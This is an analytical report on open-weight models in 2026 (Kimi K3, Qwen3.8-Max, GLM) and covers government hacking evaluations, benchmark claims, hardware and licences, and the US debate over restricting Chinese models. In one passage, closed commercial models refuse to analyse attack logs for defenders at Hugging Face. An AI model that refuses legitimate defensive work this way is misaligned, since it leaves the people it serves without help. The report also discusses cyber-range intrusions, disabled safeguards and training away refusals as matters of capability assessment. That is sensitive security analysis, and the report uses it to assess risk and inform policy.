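An attacker does not have to stop at 100 million tokens, and a higher limit can raise a model's score considerably. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex completed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. This suggests that K3's single success in ten attempts understates what an attacker willing to use more tokens could get from it.

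The objection is a good reason not to treat the scores as a ceiling, but it casts less doubt on the lag, because closed models also improve with more tokens. UK AISI repeated its comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

But the same number of tokens costs much more with some models than with others. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could pay for one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4 Pro did poorly on that range. The price of an attempt matters a good deal for a model like K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently had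 a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But in a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders.

Other researchers have estimated similar lags. Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind in hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed ones had been six to seven months before. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On its hacking index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

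That lag looks longer than UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, but Epoch AI counted back from October, while UK AISI counts back from the day the open-weight model came out. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by UK AISI's method it was about five months behind GPT-5.4.

Open-weight models may be closer in general ability. Epoch AI put the average gap for 2026 at four months as of May. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and that its successor, K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind in November. These gaps are shorter than the lags CAISI found, which were eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. CAISI's private benchmarks may account for part of the difference. The hacking figures are more relevant to cyberattacks, since a model can be three months behind at most things and further behind at building exploits.

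### No official test of Qwen3.8-Max

No government body appears to have published a test of Qwen3.8-Max. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's work included assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none of Alibaba's model. Neither UK AISI nor METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, seems to have published one. In October, Epoch AI named GLM-5.3 the top open-weight model for hacking, so if it has scored Qwen3.8-Max on its hacking index, the score is no higher than 160.

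Perhaps CAISI and UK AISI have published no test of Qwen3.8-Max because neither thought it was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking. UK AISI said in July that it had picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was such a candidate. The institutes may also have tested Qwen3.8-Max and not published the results. Lack of time cannot be the reason, since they needed only a week for their preliminary test of K3, and CAISI tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched eleven days after Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max. Access was not a problem either once the weights were out.

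K3 is the nearest available substitute for Qwen3.8-Max. It came out less than three weeks earlier, it is similar in size, and its developer made similar claims about it. One might therefore guess that Qwen3.8-Max can sometimes get through a weakly defended network but struggles to build the most serious exploits. This is only a guess, because GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed quite differently on the same range despite coming out within a few months of each other.

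### Applying the lag to a model of November 2026

UK AISI's estimate can be turned into a rough forecast. On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. It is better protected than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for a run with GPT-6.2 Astra.

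The test was still easier for the models than a real attack would be. The range's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was there to respond to an intrusion, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, then between March and June 2027 someone will publish an open-weight model that is about as good at hacking. The window would be a little earlier if counted from GPT-6 Astra, which was already out in October.

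The calculation assumes that open-weight developers can follow a sudden jump as quickly as they followed the steadier progress before it. UK AISI said its figures could not predict whether they would. The evidence since the jump of April 2026 is mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", and the version tested in April did so in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Only three months later, K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and with so few attempts the difference could be chance. But Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's index, and more than six months after it appeared, no open-weight model had reached that score. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

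The estimate also assumes that models with similar average scores can do the same things. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on the range. Zero Energy requires even longer independent work, so an attack of that kind seems more likely to come late in the window.

For a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra to become openly available, its developer has to publish the weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all published weights in the summer of 2026, but the developer of such a model might prefer to sell access to it, and the Chinese government might not let a Chinese developer release the weights.

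## August 2026: what Alibaba released and how near it came to Fable 5

On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called it second only to Fable 5. Outsiders could test the claim properly from August, when Alibaba opened the model to customers and published its weights and a table of scores. By Alibaba's figures, the model was clearly behind Fable 5 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most independent rankings put it between fourth and tenth place.

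### When the weights came out

Alibaba says it launched the hosted model, the version on its own cloud, on 3 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives the date as 2 August, probably because it was still that evening in California.

Reports also disagree about when the weights were released. The Qwen team's GitHub page gives 12 August. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) gives 13 August, but is timestamped 00:22. If that is Beijing time, it was still 12 August in London and Washington. The Chinese news site Phoenix puts the upload late on 12 August in Beijing, so 12 August is the right date in all three places.

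On 14 August the Qwen team published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. In September Alibaba updated the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the update as proprietary, with no weights available. Alibaba's paying customers therefore had a newer model than the people who had downloaded the weights in August.

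Alibaba's launch statement called Qwen3.8-Max its "largest and most capable" flagship, which was true only among Alibaba's own models. Kimi K3 has more parameters (weights), and Moonshot had released it for download in July, as Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) notes. Qwen3.8-Max was the first model Alibaba let people download from its top "Max" line, which it started in January 2025.

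### Alibaba's own scores

Alibaba's table, on the model card that accompanies the download, covers 31 benchmarks. It gives a score for Fable 5 on 26 of them. Qwen3.8-Max is behind on 17, ahead on seven and level on two. These are some of the wins and losses:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in real software projects | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
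| FrontierSWE | Complete long, difficult software projects | 73.5 | 88.8 | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| HLE, without tools | Answer expert academic questions | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| CoWorkBench (in-house) | Complete long office tasks | 74.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work through a computer's command line | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| PaperBench | Write the code behind AI research papers | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
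| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |

Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5 most in software engineering, by 12 to 15 points on three benchmarks. According to Anthropic, this was also the skill that the operators it linked to Alibaba had tried hardest to copy from Claude. Qwen3.8-Max's biggest lead is on IFBench, but Alibaba had been ahead on that test for a while. Its previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, had already scored 79.1, so the new result is weak evidence about whether Alibaba was catching up.

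Qwen3.8-Max would also have to beat every other model to be second only to Fable 5. It wins 13 benchmarks against GPT-5.6 Sol, loses 14 and ties one. It does better against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, leading on 21 of 31. The table leaves out Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Opus 5, both of which beat Qwen3.8-Max in some outside rankings when it launched.

Alibaba built five of the benchmarks itself, which might favour its own model. Qwen3.8-Max still lost to Fable 5 on four of them, but it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four. Without these five, its record against GPT-5.6 Sol is nine wins, 13 losses and a tie, which makes second place hard to defend even on the figures Alibaba chose to publish.

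### How Alibaba ran the tests

Alibaba tested Qwen3.8-Max itself but took some of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and the rivals' announcements. This matters because a model's score depends partly on its harness, the program that lets it run commands and read the results. Alibaba ran many of the coding tests in Claude Code, the Anthropic tool that it had reportedly banned its staff from using.

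On Terminal-Bench, Alibaba gave its model up to five hours per task and averaged ten runs. The scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came from Artificial Analysis and OpenAI, which used other harnesses. Vals AI, another testing company, kept the benchmark's original time limits and got 67.4 for Qwen3.8-Max, according to Latent Space's *Qwen 3.8 Max(2.4T) and 27B, new open weights models* (2026). That is 19 points below Alibaba's figure, so a two-point lead over Fable 5 means very little. The Vals score alone doesn't show how far the model is behind Fable 5, which would require testing both in the same way.

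For PaperBench, the other well-known win, Alibaba used a mode that grades the code a model writes without checking whether the code reproduces the paper's results. The grader was an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. Alibaba also notes that Fable 5's results "may involve fallbacks", which probably means that another model sometimes answered in its place. If so, Fable 5 might have scored higher without the fallbacks.

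Some of Alibaba's choices were fair. For SWE-bench Pro, it corrected faulty tasks and reran all the models on the corrected set. Forkast tells developers to treat the whole table as marketing, which goes a little too far. A company has little reason to invent defeats, so the 17 losses to Fable 5 are more believable than the seven wins.

### Independent results

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of useful work into one Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives Qwen3.8-Max 56 points at launch, ten more than Qwen3.7-Max, the same as Opus 4.8 and one fewer than Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published later in August, gives it 58 and Kimi K3 60. Artificial Analysis seems to have recalculated the index in between, since other models' scores rose by similar amounts. By the later scores, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth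 overall and second among open-weight models.

Qwen3.8-Max did better on some of the separate tests. On simulated requests from bank customers, it scored 51.3%, the highest of any model that Artificial Analysis had tested. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on professional tasks, it scored 1,739, about the same as Fable 5 (1,743) and below Opus 5 (1,846).

According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max reached this result by taking 64 steps per GDPval-AA task, compared with 14 for its predecessor. Across the whole index, a task cost $1.14, more than twice as much as with Qwen3.7-Max and about a third more than with K3, even though Alibaba had cut its prices. On a test of factual knowledge, the model's accuracy stayed at about 31%, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often it answers wrongly when it could decline to answer, rose from 23% to 40%.

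The website Arena asks people to vote between two anonymous answers and turns the votes into Elo ratings. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of winning a vote by ten, the same ratio as on CAISI's scale. Alibaba's launch statement puts Qwen3.8-Max fifth in Arena's ranking for text, fourth for building the visible part of websites and second for vision, meaning questions about images. In the vision ranking it had 1,301 points and Fable 5 had 1,315, so Fable 5 should win about 52% of the votes between the two. The vision ranking fits Alibaba's July claim best, but it does not apply to the downloadable version, which cannot take images.

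Vals AI was less favourable. Latent Space reports that Vals AI gave Qwen3.8-Max 66.1 on its index, ranking it tenth of 43 models and second among open-weight ones. Qwen3.8-Max matched Opus 4.7's score at a cost of $2.68 per test, compared with $6.17 for Opus. Together, the outside results put Qwen3.8-Max among the top ten models of August 2026, and arguably the top five, but they support second place only for images.

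Qwen3.8-Max did not hold its position for long. Two days after Alibaba published the weights, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis has since moved to harder tests, on which Alibaba's September update scores 34, against a median of 44 for comparable models. Alibaba's score fell from 58 to 34 largely because of the new tests, but the gap to the median shows how far competitors had advanced in a few months. By early December the leading public models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis had scored at 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

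### How the model works

Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 92 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks ten of them for each token. An eleventh expert processes every token. The model therefore uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4%, for each token, and needs roughly as much computing as an ordinary model of 95 billion parameters. But the router may pick different experts for the next token, so the machine still has to store all 2.4 trillion parameters and have them ready to use.

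Long texts also require more computation, because a standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. According to the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, only 23 of the 92 layers in Qwen3.8-Max do this, while the other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size.

The download shares this design with the hosted model but lacks its image support and built-in tools. Its default working memory is about 262,000 tokens, compared with the hosted model's million, though users with the hardware can extend it to match. It also writes out its reasoning before every answer, and users cannot turn this off. Alibaba has not disclosed the training data for either version, so outsiders cannot use it to check Anthropic's accusation. The model card contains no safety results.

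### Who can run it

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Others then quantize them, which means rounding the numbers more coarsely. This saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. The table applies the formula to both of Alibaba's models and adds the number of Nvidia B300 chips, each with 268 gigabytes of memory, that vLLM's developers recommend for the larger one.

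| Bits per parameter | Qwen3.8-Max download | B300 chips recommended | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,800 GB | 24 | 54 GB |
| 8 | 2,400 GB | 16 | 27 GB |
| 4 | 1,200 GB | 8 | 13.5 GB |
| 1 | 300 GB | – | 3.4 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger because quantization usually leaves the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. For example, the 4-bit version for Nvidia chips takes up about 1,450 gigabytes. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

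At 16 bits, the model needs three servers with eight chips each, which is practical only for cloud companies, large firms, well-funded laboratories and governments. At 4 bits it fits on one such server, which a small company or a criminal group could rent by the hour. At about one bit it would fit into the memory of a very expensive desktop workstation, though it would run slowly and probably lose much of its ability. An ordinary gaming computer has far too little memory even for that version. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, so anyone who wanted to train away its refusals would need more hardware than the table lists.

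Other companies quickly made the model easier to run. By 13 August vLLM's developers were testing it across several machines. Red Hat, an American software company, offers a version with a quarter of the experts removed, which needs about a fifth less memory. NVIDIA published instructions for running the model on its chips and for training it further. People without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company to run the released model for them, and Artificial Analysis lists four that do so.

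### The smaller model

Qwen3.8-27B has no experts, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The programmer Simon Willison runs it on a laptop. Unlike the large download, it accepts images and video.

Qwen 3.8 27B is also surprisingly good for its size. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it equalled GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, and came within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The large Qwen model was only six points ahead on the August index.

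The gap looks wider on the harder tests that Artificial Analysis now uses. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the small model 20 points, above the median of 11 for its size but below the large model's 34. The large model's September update may account for part of the gap. Harder tests also tend to favour large models, which hold more knowledge and are better at sustaining long tasks.

Qwen3.8-27B could matter more for misuse than its scores imply, because it fits on a graphics card. The cost of hardware limits who can run the 2.4-trillion-parameter model or remove its safeguards, but it is hardly a barrier with the smaller one. GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about four months behind the frontier at hacking, needs a server. If Qwen3.8-27B were nearly as capable at hacking, an attacker could do the same work at home, without a hosting company that might notice. The general index does not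 measure hacking, so Qwen3.8-27B's score of 52 is no evidence that it is that capable.

### The licence

Alibaba published the small model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it under light conditions. The large model has its own licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as similar to the MIT licence, which is also very permissive, with two additions aimed at big businesses.

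A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to credit the model. A business that sells access to the model, or sells an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Forkast and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) apply that threshold to the business's total revenue, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* seems to apply it to the product's revenue. If total revenue counts, every large cloud company has to negotiate with Alibaba before offering the model.

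According to Forkast, selling access includes letting customers fine-tune the model on the seller's machines. eWeek adds that companies don't need the separate licence for internal use, however much they earn, or for some single-purpose tools.

Early in August one user claimed that the licence barred people in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from downloading the model. Latent Space reported the claim as unresolved before Alibaba had published the weights. On 13 August Forkast wrote that it had found no explicit geographic limits. None of Forkast, eWeek or *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* mentions a ban on any particular use, such as military work.

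The licence therefore protects Alibaba's cloud business and does nothing for security. It constrains companies with lawyers and more than $50 million in revenue, which are the least likely to misuse the model. Large hosting companies also tend to check their customers and watch for abuse more than smaller ones do, so discouraging them may push some users towards hosts with weaker safeguards.

### Why Alibaba opened its top model

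Alibaba has said little about its reasons for releasing the weights. The model card mentions the "widespread community adoption" of its two earlier open-weight series, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, and eWeek reports that Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models across the Qwen family. That popularity explains why Alibaba would keep publishing models, but not why it would release its best ones, which it had kept closed while building that following.

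Competition is a more convincing reason. While Alibaba kept its Max models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai alternated at the top of the open-weight rankings. Latent Space cites the argument that free models of this quality had reduced what Alibaba could charge for a closed one, so it had more to gain from getting developers to build on Qwen. Some people had also doubted Alibaba's commitment to open models after several Qwen staff left in 2025 and new managers released more closed ones.

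Alibaba could also expect to earn money from the release. Few downloaders can run a model this large, and many who try it will pay someone to host it. Alibaba sells the version with images, tools and a longer memory, and the licence gives it a claim on any competitor that grows large. eWeek describes the free small model as a way to attract developers who may later pay for the large one. Forkast reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong, so investors seem to have liked the plan. Forkast also suggests that Alibaba wanted to publish before governments tightened their rules, but offers no evidence beyond the timing.

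Three months later, on 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which also has 2.4 trillion parameters, and went back to its old practice of keeping the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba will still publish the small and medium-sized models in the new series. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that this time Alibaba claimed better coding scores than Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

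Alibaba released the weights of its best model when it was behind Kimi K3, and withheld those of its next one when it thought it was ahead. Two releases are limited evidence, and new Chinese export rules may have influenced the second decision. But the pattern fits the commercial explanation well, since publishing weights helps a developer that trails its rivals gain users, and a leading developer has more to lose by doing so.

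## July and August 2026: Washington debates restricting Chinese models

In July 2026 the Trump administration discussed at least seven ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models and threatened their developers with sanctions. It appears to have adopted none of these restrictions by the end of August. Kimi K3 set off the debate, most of which took place before Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August. But officials usually spoke of Chinese developers as a group, so most of the options could have applied to Alibaba too.

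Some officials had wanted restrictions well before K3. On 15 July, the day before its launch, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) described weeks of rumours about a coming White House move. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that parts of the administration had tried to introduce de facto bans in 2025, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped every attempt. Some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

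### What officials considered

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. Axios' source said this would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The effect would probably be less direct. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that the list restricts what foreign companies can buy from America, such as chips and software, not what Americans receive, such as published weights. A listing would work mainly by making American companies wary of dealing with Moonshot or Alibaba, and by making it harder for the developers to get equipment for their next models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the administration held off listing DeepSeek in June, it also held off on more than 100 other Chinese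 firms that an interagency panel had approved for the list.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that officials had also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Sanctions typically freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. They could keep American money out of Moonshot, which was raising funds at a valuation of up to $50 billion, but they would not stop anyone from downloading K3. They could also hurt Alibaba's international business, which is much larger than Moonshot's.

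A cloud ban could cut the developers off from American-owned servers and perhaps stop American companies from selling access to the developers' models. Qwen3.8-Max would be unusually exposed because its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Alibaba. A ban would presumably forbid such agreements, though small hosts that do not need one might be able to keep offering the model.

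In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models, using its powers to secure domestic supply chains. Such rules can bind American users of foreign technology, so they could apply to a company that only downloads a Qwen model. Albergotti describes a narrower version, in which officials would label the models a supply-chain risk, limiting their use by companies that sell to the government.

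The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody knows how to rule out a hidden backdoor in a model's weights, so for a cautious company the order would have amounted to a ban. It would have greatly affected users of Qwen3.8-Max, most of whom can reach the model only through a host, but would have had little effect on people running Qwen3.8-27B on a graphics card.

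The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing a public advisory about the threat from Chinese AI developers. It would have had no legal force, but a company that ignored it and then suffered a breach would have had to explain why it ignored the warning.

Finally, officials discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed out that the Pentagon already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek (Cotton, 2026). He proposed extending the ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the whole government. He was mainly worried about Cursor, a programming tool with an agent built on Kimi, because large defence contractors use it to write software for the Pentagon.

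An outright ban on downloads would have been very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware notes that regulators would struggle to see which model a company runs on machines with no internet connection. Once a company has fine-tuned a Chinese model and combined it with others, it is also difficult to say where the Chinese model ends. People familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials were relying on procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure to get American companies to drop the models on their own.

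Restrictions on American users can protect them from dangers in the models they run, such as backdoors, built-in censorship or faulty code, but they don't stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence service from using its own copy of the weights. UK AISI and CAISI had tested for this second danger in July, so the government's best published evidence had little relevance to most of the options it was considering.

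### The accusation against Moonshot

Distillation gave the administration a different reason to act. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government could sanction foreign developers caught stealing from American companies. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had written the April memo on distillation, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. According to Quartz (2026), he said Moonshot had avoided detection by building an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with banned Nvidia chips, "likely to train its AI models".

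Kratsios published no evidence for any of this, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* points out. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, which makes the charge more plausible, but that accusation concerned earlier models.

Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes this distinction as a possible basis for punishing Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models broadly. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that crossed the line into theft. His wording could cover Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June, but Kratsios accused only Moonshot.

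China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) rejected the charge in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also said, without giving evidence, that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It promised to take all necessary measures if the United States substantially harmed China's interests, and cited the American companies publicly opposing sanctions.

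MOFCOM's most specific argument was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones to be copies of them. The dates partly support this for K3. Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June, so Moonshot must have collected any answers from it before the shutdown or in the 16 days between the model's return and K3's launch. But distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, and a developer can train a mostly finished model on the answers. The short interval makes heavy copying from Fable harder but does not rule it out.

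### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had come forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have opposed the restrictions. Neither company publicly asked for a ban.

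OpenAI's public statements were mixed. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that having more models was good. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The company had not explained how the framework would work. A few days later, it signed an industry letter defending open weights.

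Anthropic became the only frontier developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on the company's website on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one trained secretly for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well raise that risk, but that stopping American companies from using them would not lower it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong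 objection to most of the measures officials were considering.

He instead called for the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop the smuggling that gets around existing controls, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also said all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety testing before release.

Mandatory testing could restrict open weights more than Amodei's post implies. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters on its servers and try again. Those filters would not protect a model that people download and run themselves, so a government that enforced the test might have to forbid publishing the weights. Amodei mentions research that could make open-weight models safer, but until it succeeds, his proposal might keep the most capable American models closed even without a ban on open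 weights. The proposal would not have applied to Qwen3.8-Max unless China had agreed to take part. Amodei accepts that the testing would have to be global and thinks Beijing might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

Both companies had a commercial reason to welcome restrictions. They sold access to closed models and were preparing to go public, while Chinese developers offered much cheaper alternatives. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro, and Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from the much more capable Fable 5. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim.

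### The case made by Huang, Sacks and the open letter

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, led the opposition. On 24 July he used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

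The letter makes the usual arguments about cost, competition and independence from a single provider, and concedes that developers lose control of weights after release. But it argues that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect. It defends distillation as a common technique and calls for targeted legal action against unlawful copying. It asks the government for more computing for startups and researchers, for shared training resources, and to avoid premature restrictions.

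The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or Alibaba. It argues for an open American industry and leaves unclear whether its signatories would accept restrictions that applied only to Chinese models.

On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and other officials on behalf of almost 200 startups. The association asked for continued access to open models "already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, which names Moonshot and Alibaba as examples of the developers at issue. One founder told Semafor that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" without Chinese models. Huang called the Chinese models excellent and argued that shutting China out would only push it to build its own chips and software.

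David Sacks, a technology investor, had left his post as White House AI czar in March but still had direct access to the president. On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep smaller rivals out.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but not about defence. He thought widely available models were at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's supporters could point to Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), it turned to open models during the July attack because closed commercial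 ones refused to analyse the logs. The incident shows how open weights can help a defender, but it is a weaker argument against closed models, because their developers could let vetted defenders past the filters.

The letter's signatories had money at stake as well. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models create customers for Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia may need those customers as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, openly hoped Chinese competition would lower prices. The New York Times reported that executives at Microsoft, Google and Meta worried the White House would help OpenAI and Anthropic secure their lead. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, may have feared letting the government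 decide which models companies can offer.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Even if he is right about the motives, the arguments still need answers. The most credible arguments went against the speaker's interest. Amodei called a ban useless for security even though Anthropic stood to gain from it, and the letter admitted that nobody can recall published weights even though Nvidia stood to lose if readers dwelt on that point.

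### The White House framework

On 3 August, the day Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, the administration announced it had finished a framework for reviewing frontier models, which Trump had ordered on 2 June. Officials presented it to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it, so accounts of its contents come from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

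According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework lets developers submit a model for review by several government agencies up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access even for the developer's employees. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once released.

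Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on developers cooperating before release. American companies cooperate to gain the government's goodwill. Alibaba was suing the Pentagon and had little goodwill to gain by handing over a model early. The process is also voluntary, so a bad review could not have stopped Alibaba from publishing the weights. Hoefer described restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing, which he said officials were still negotiating.

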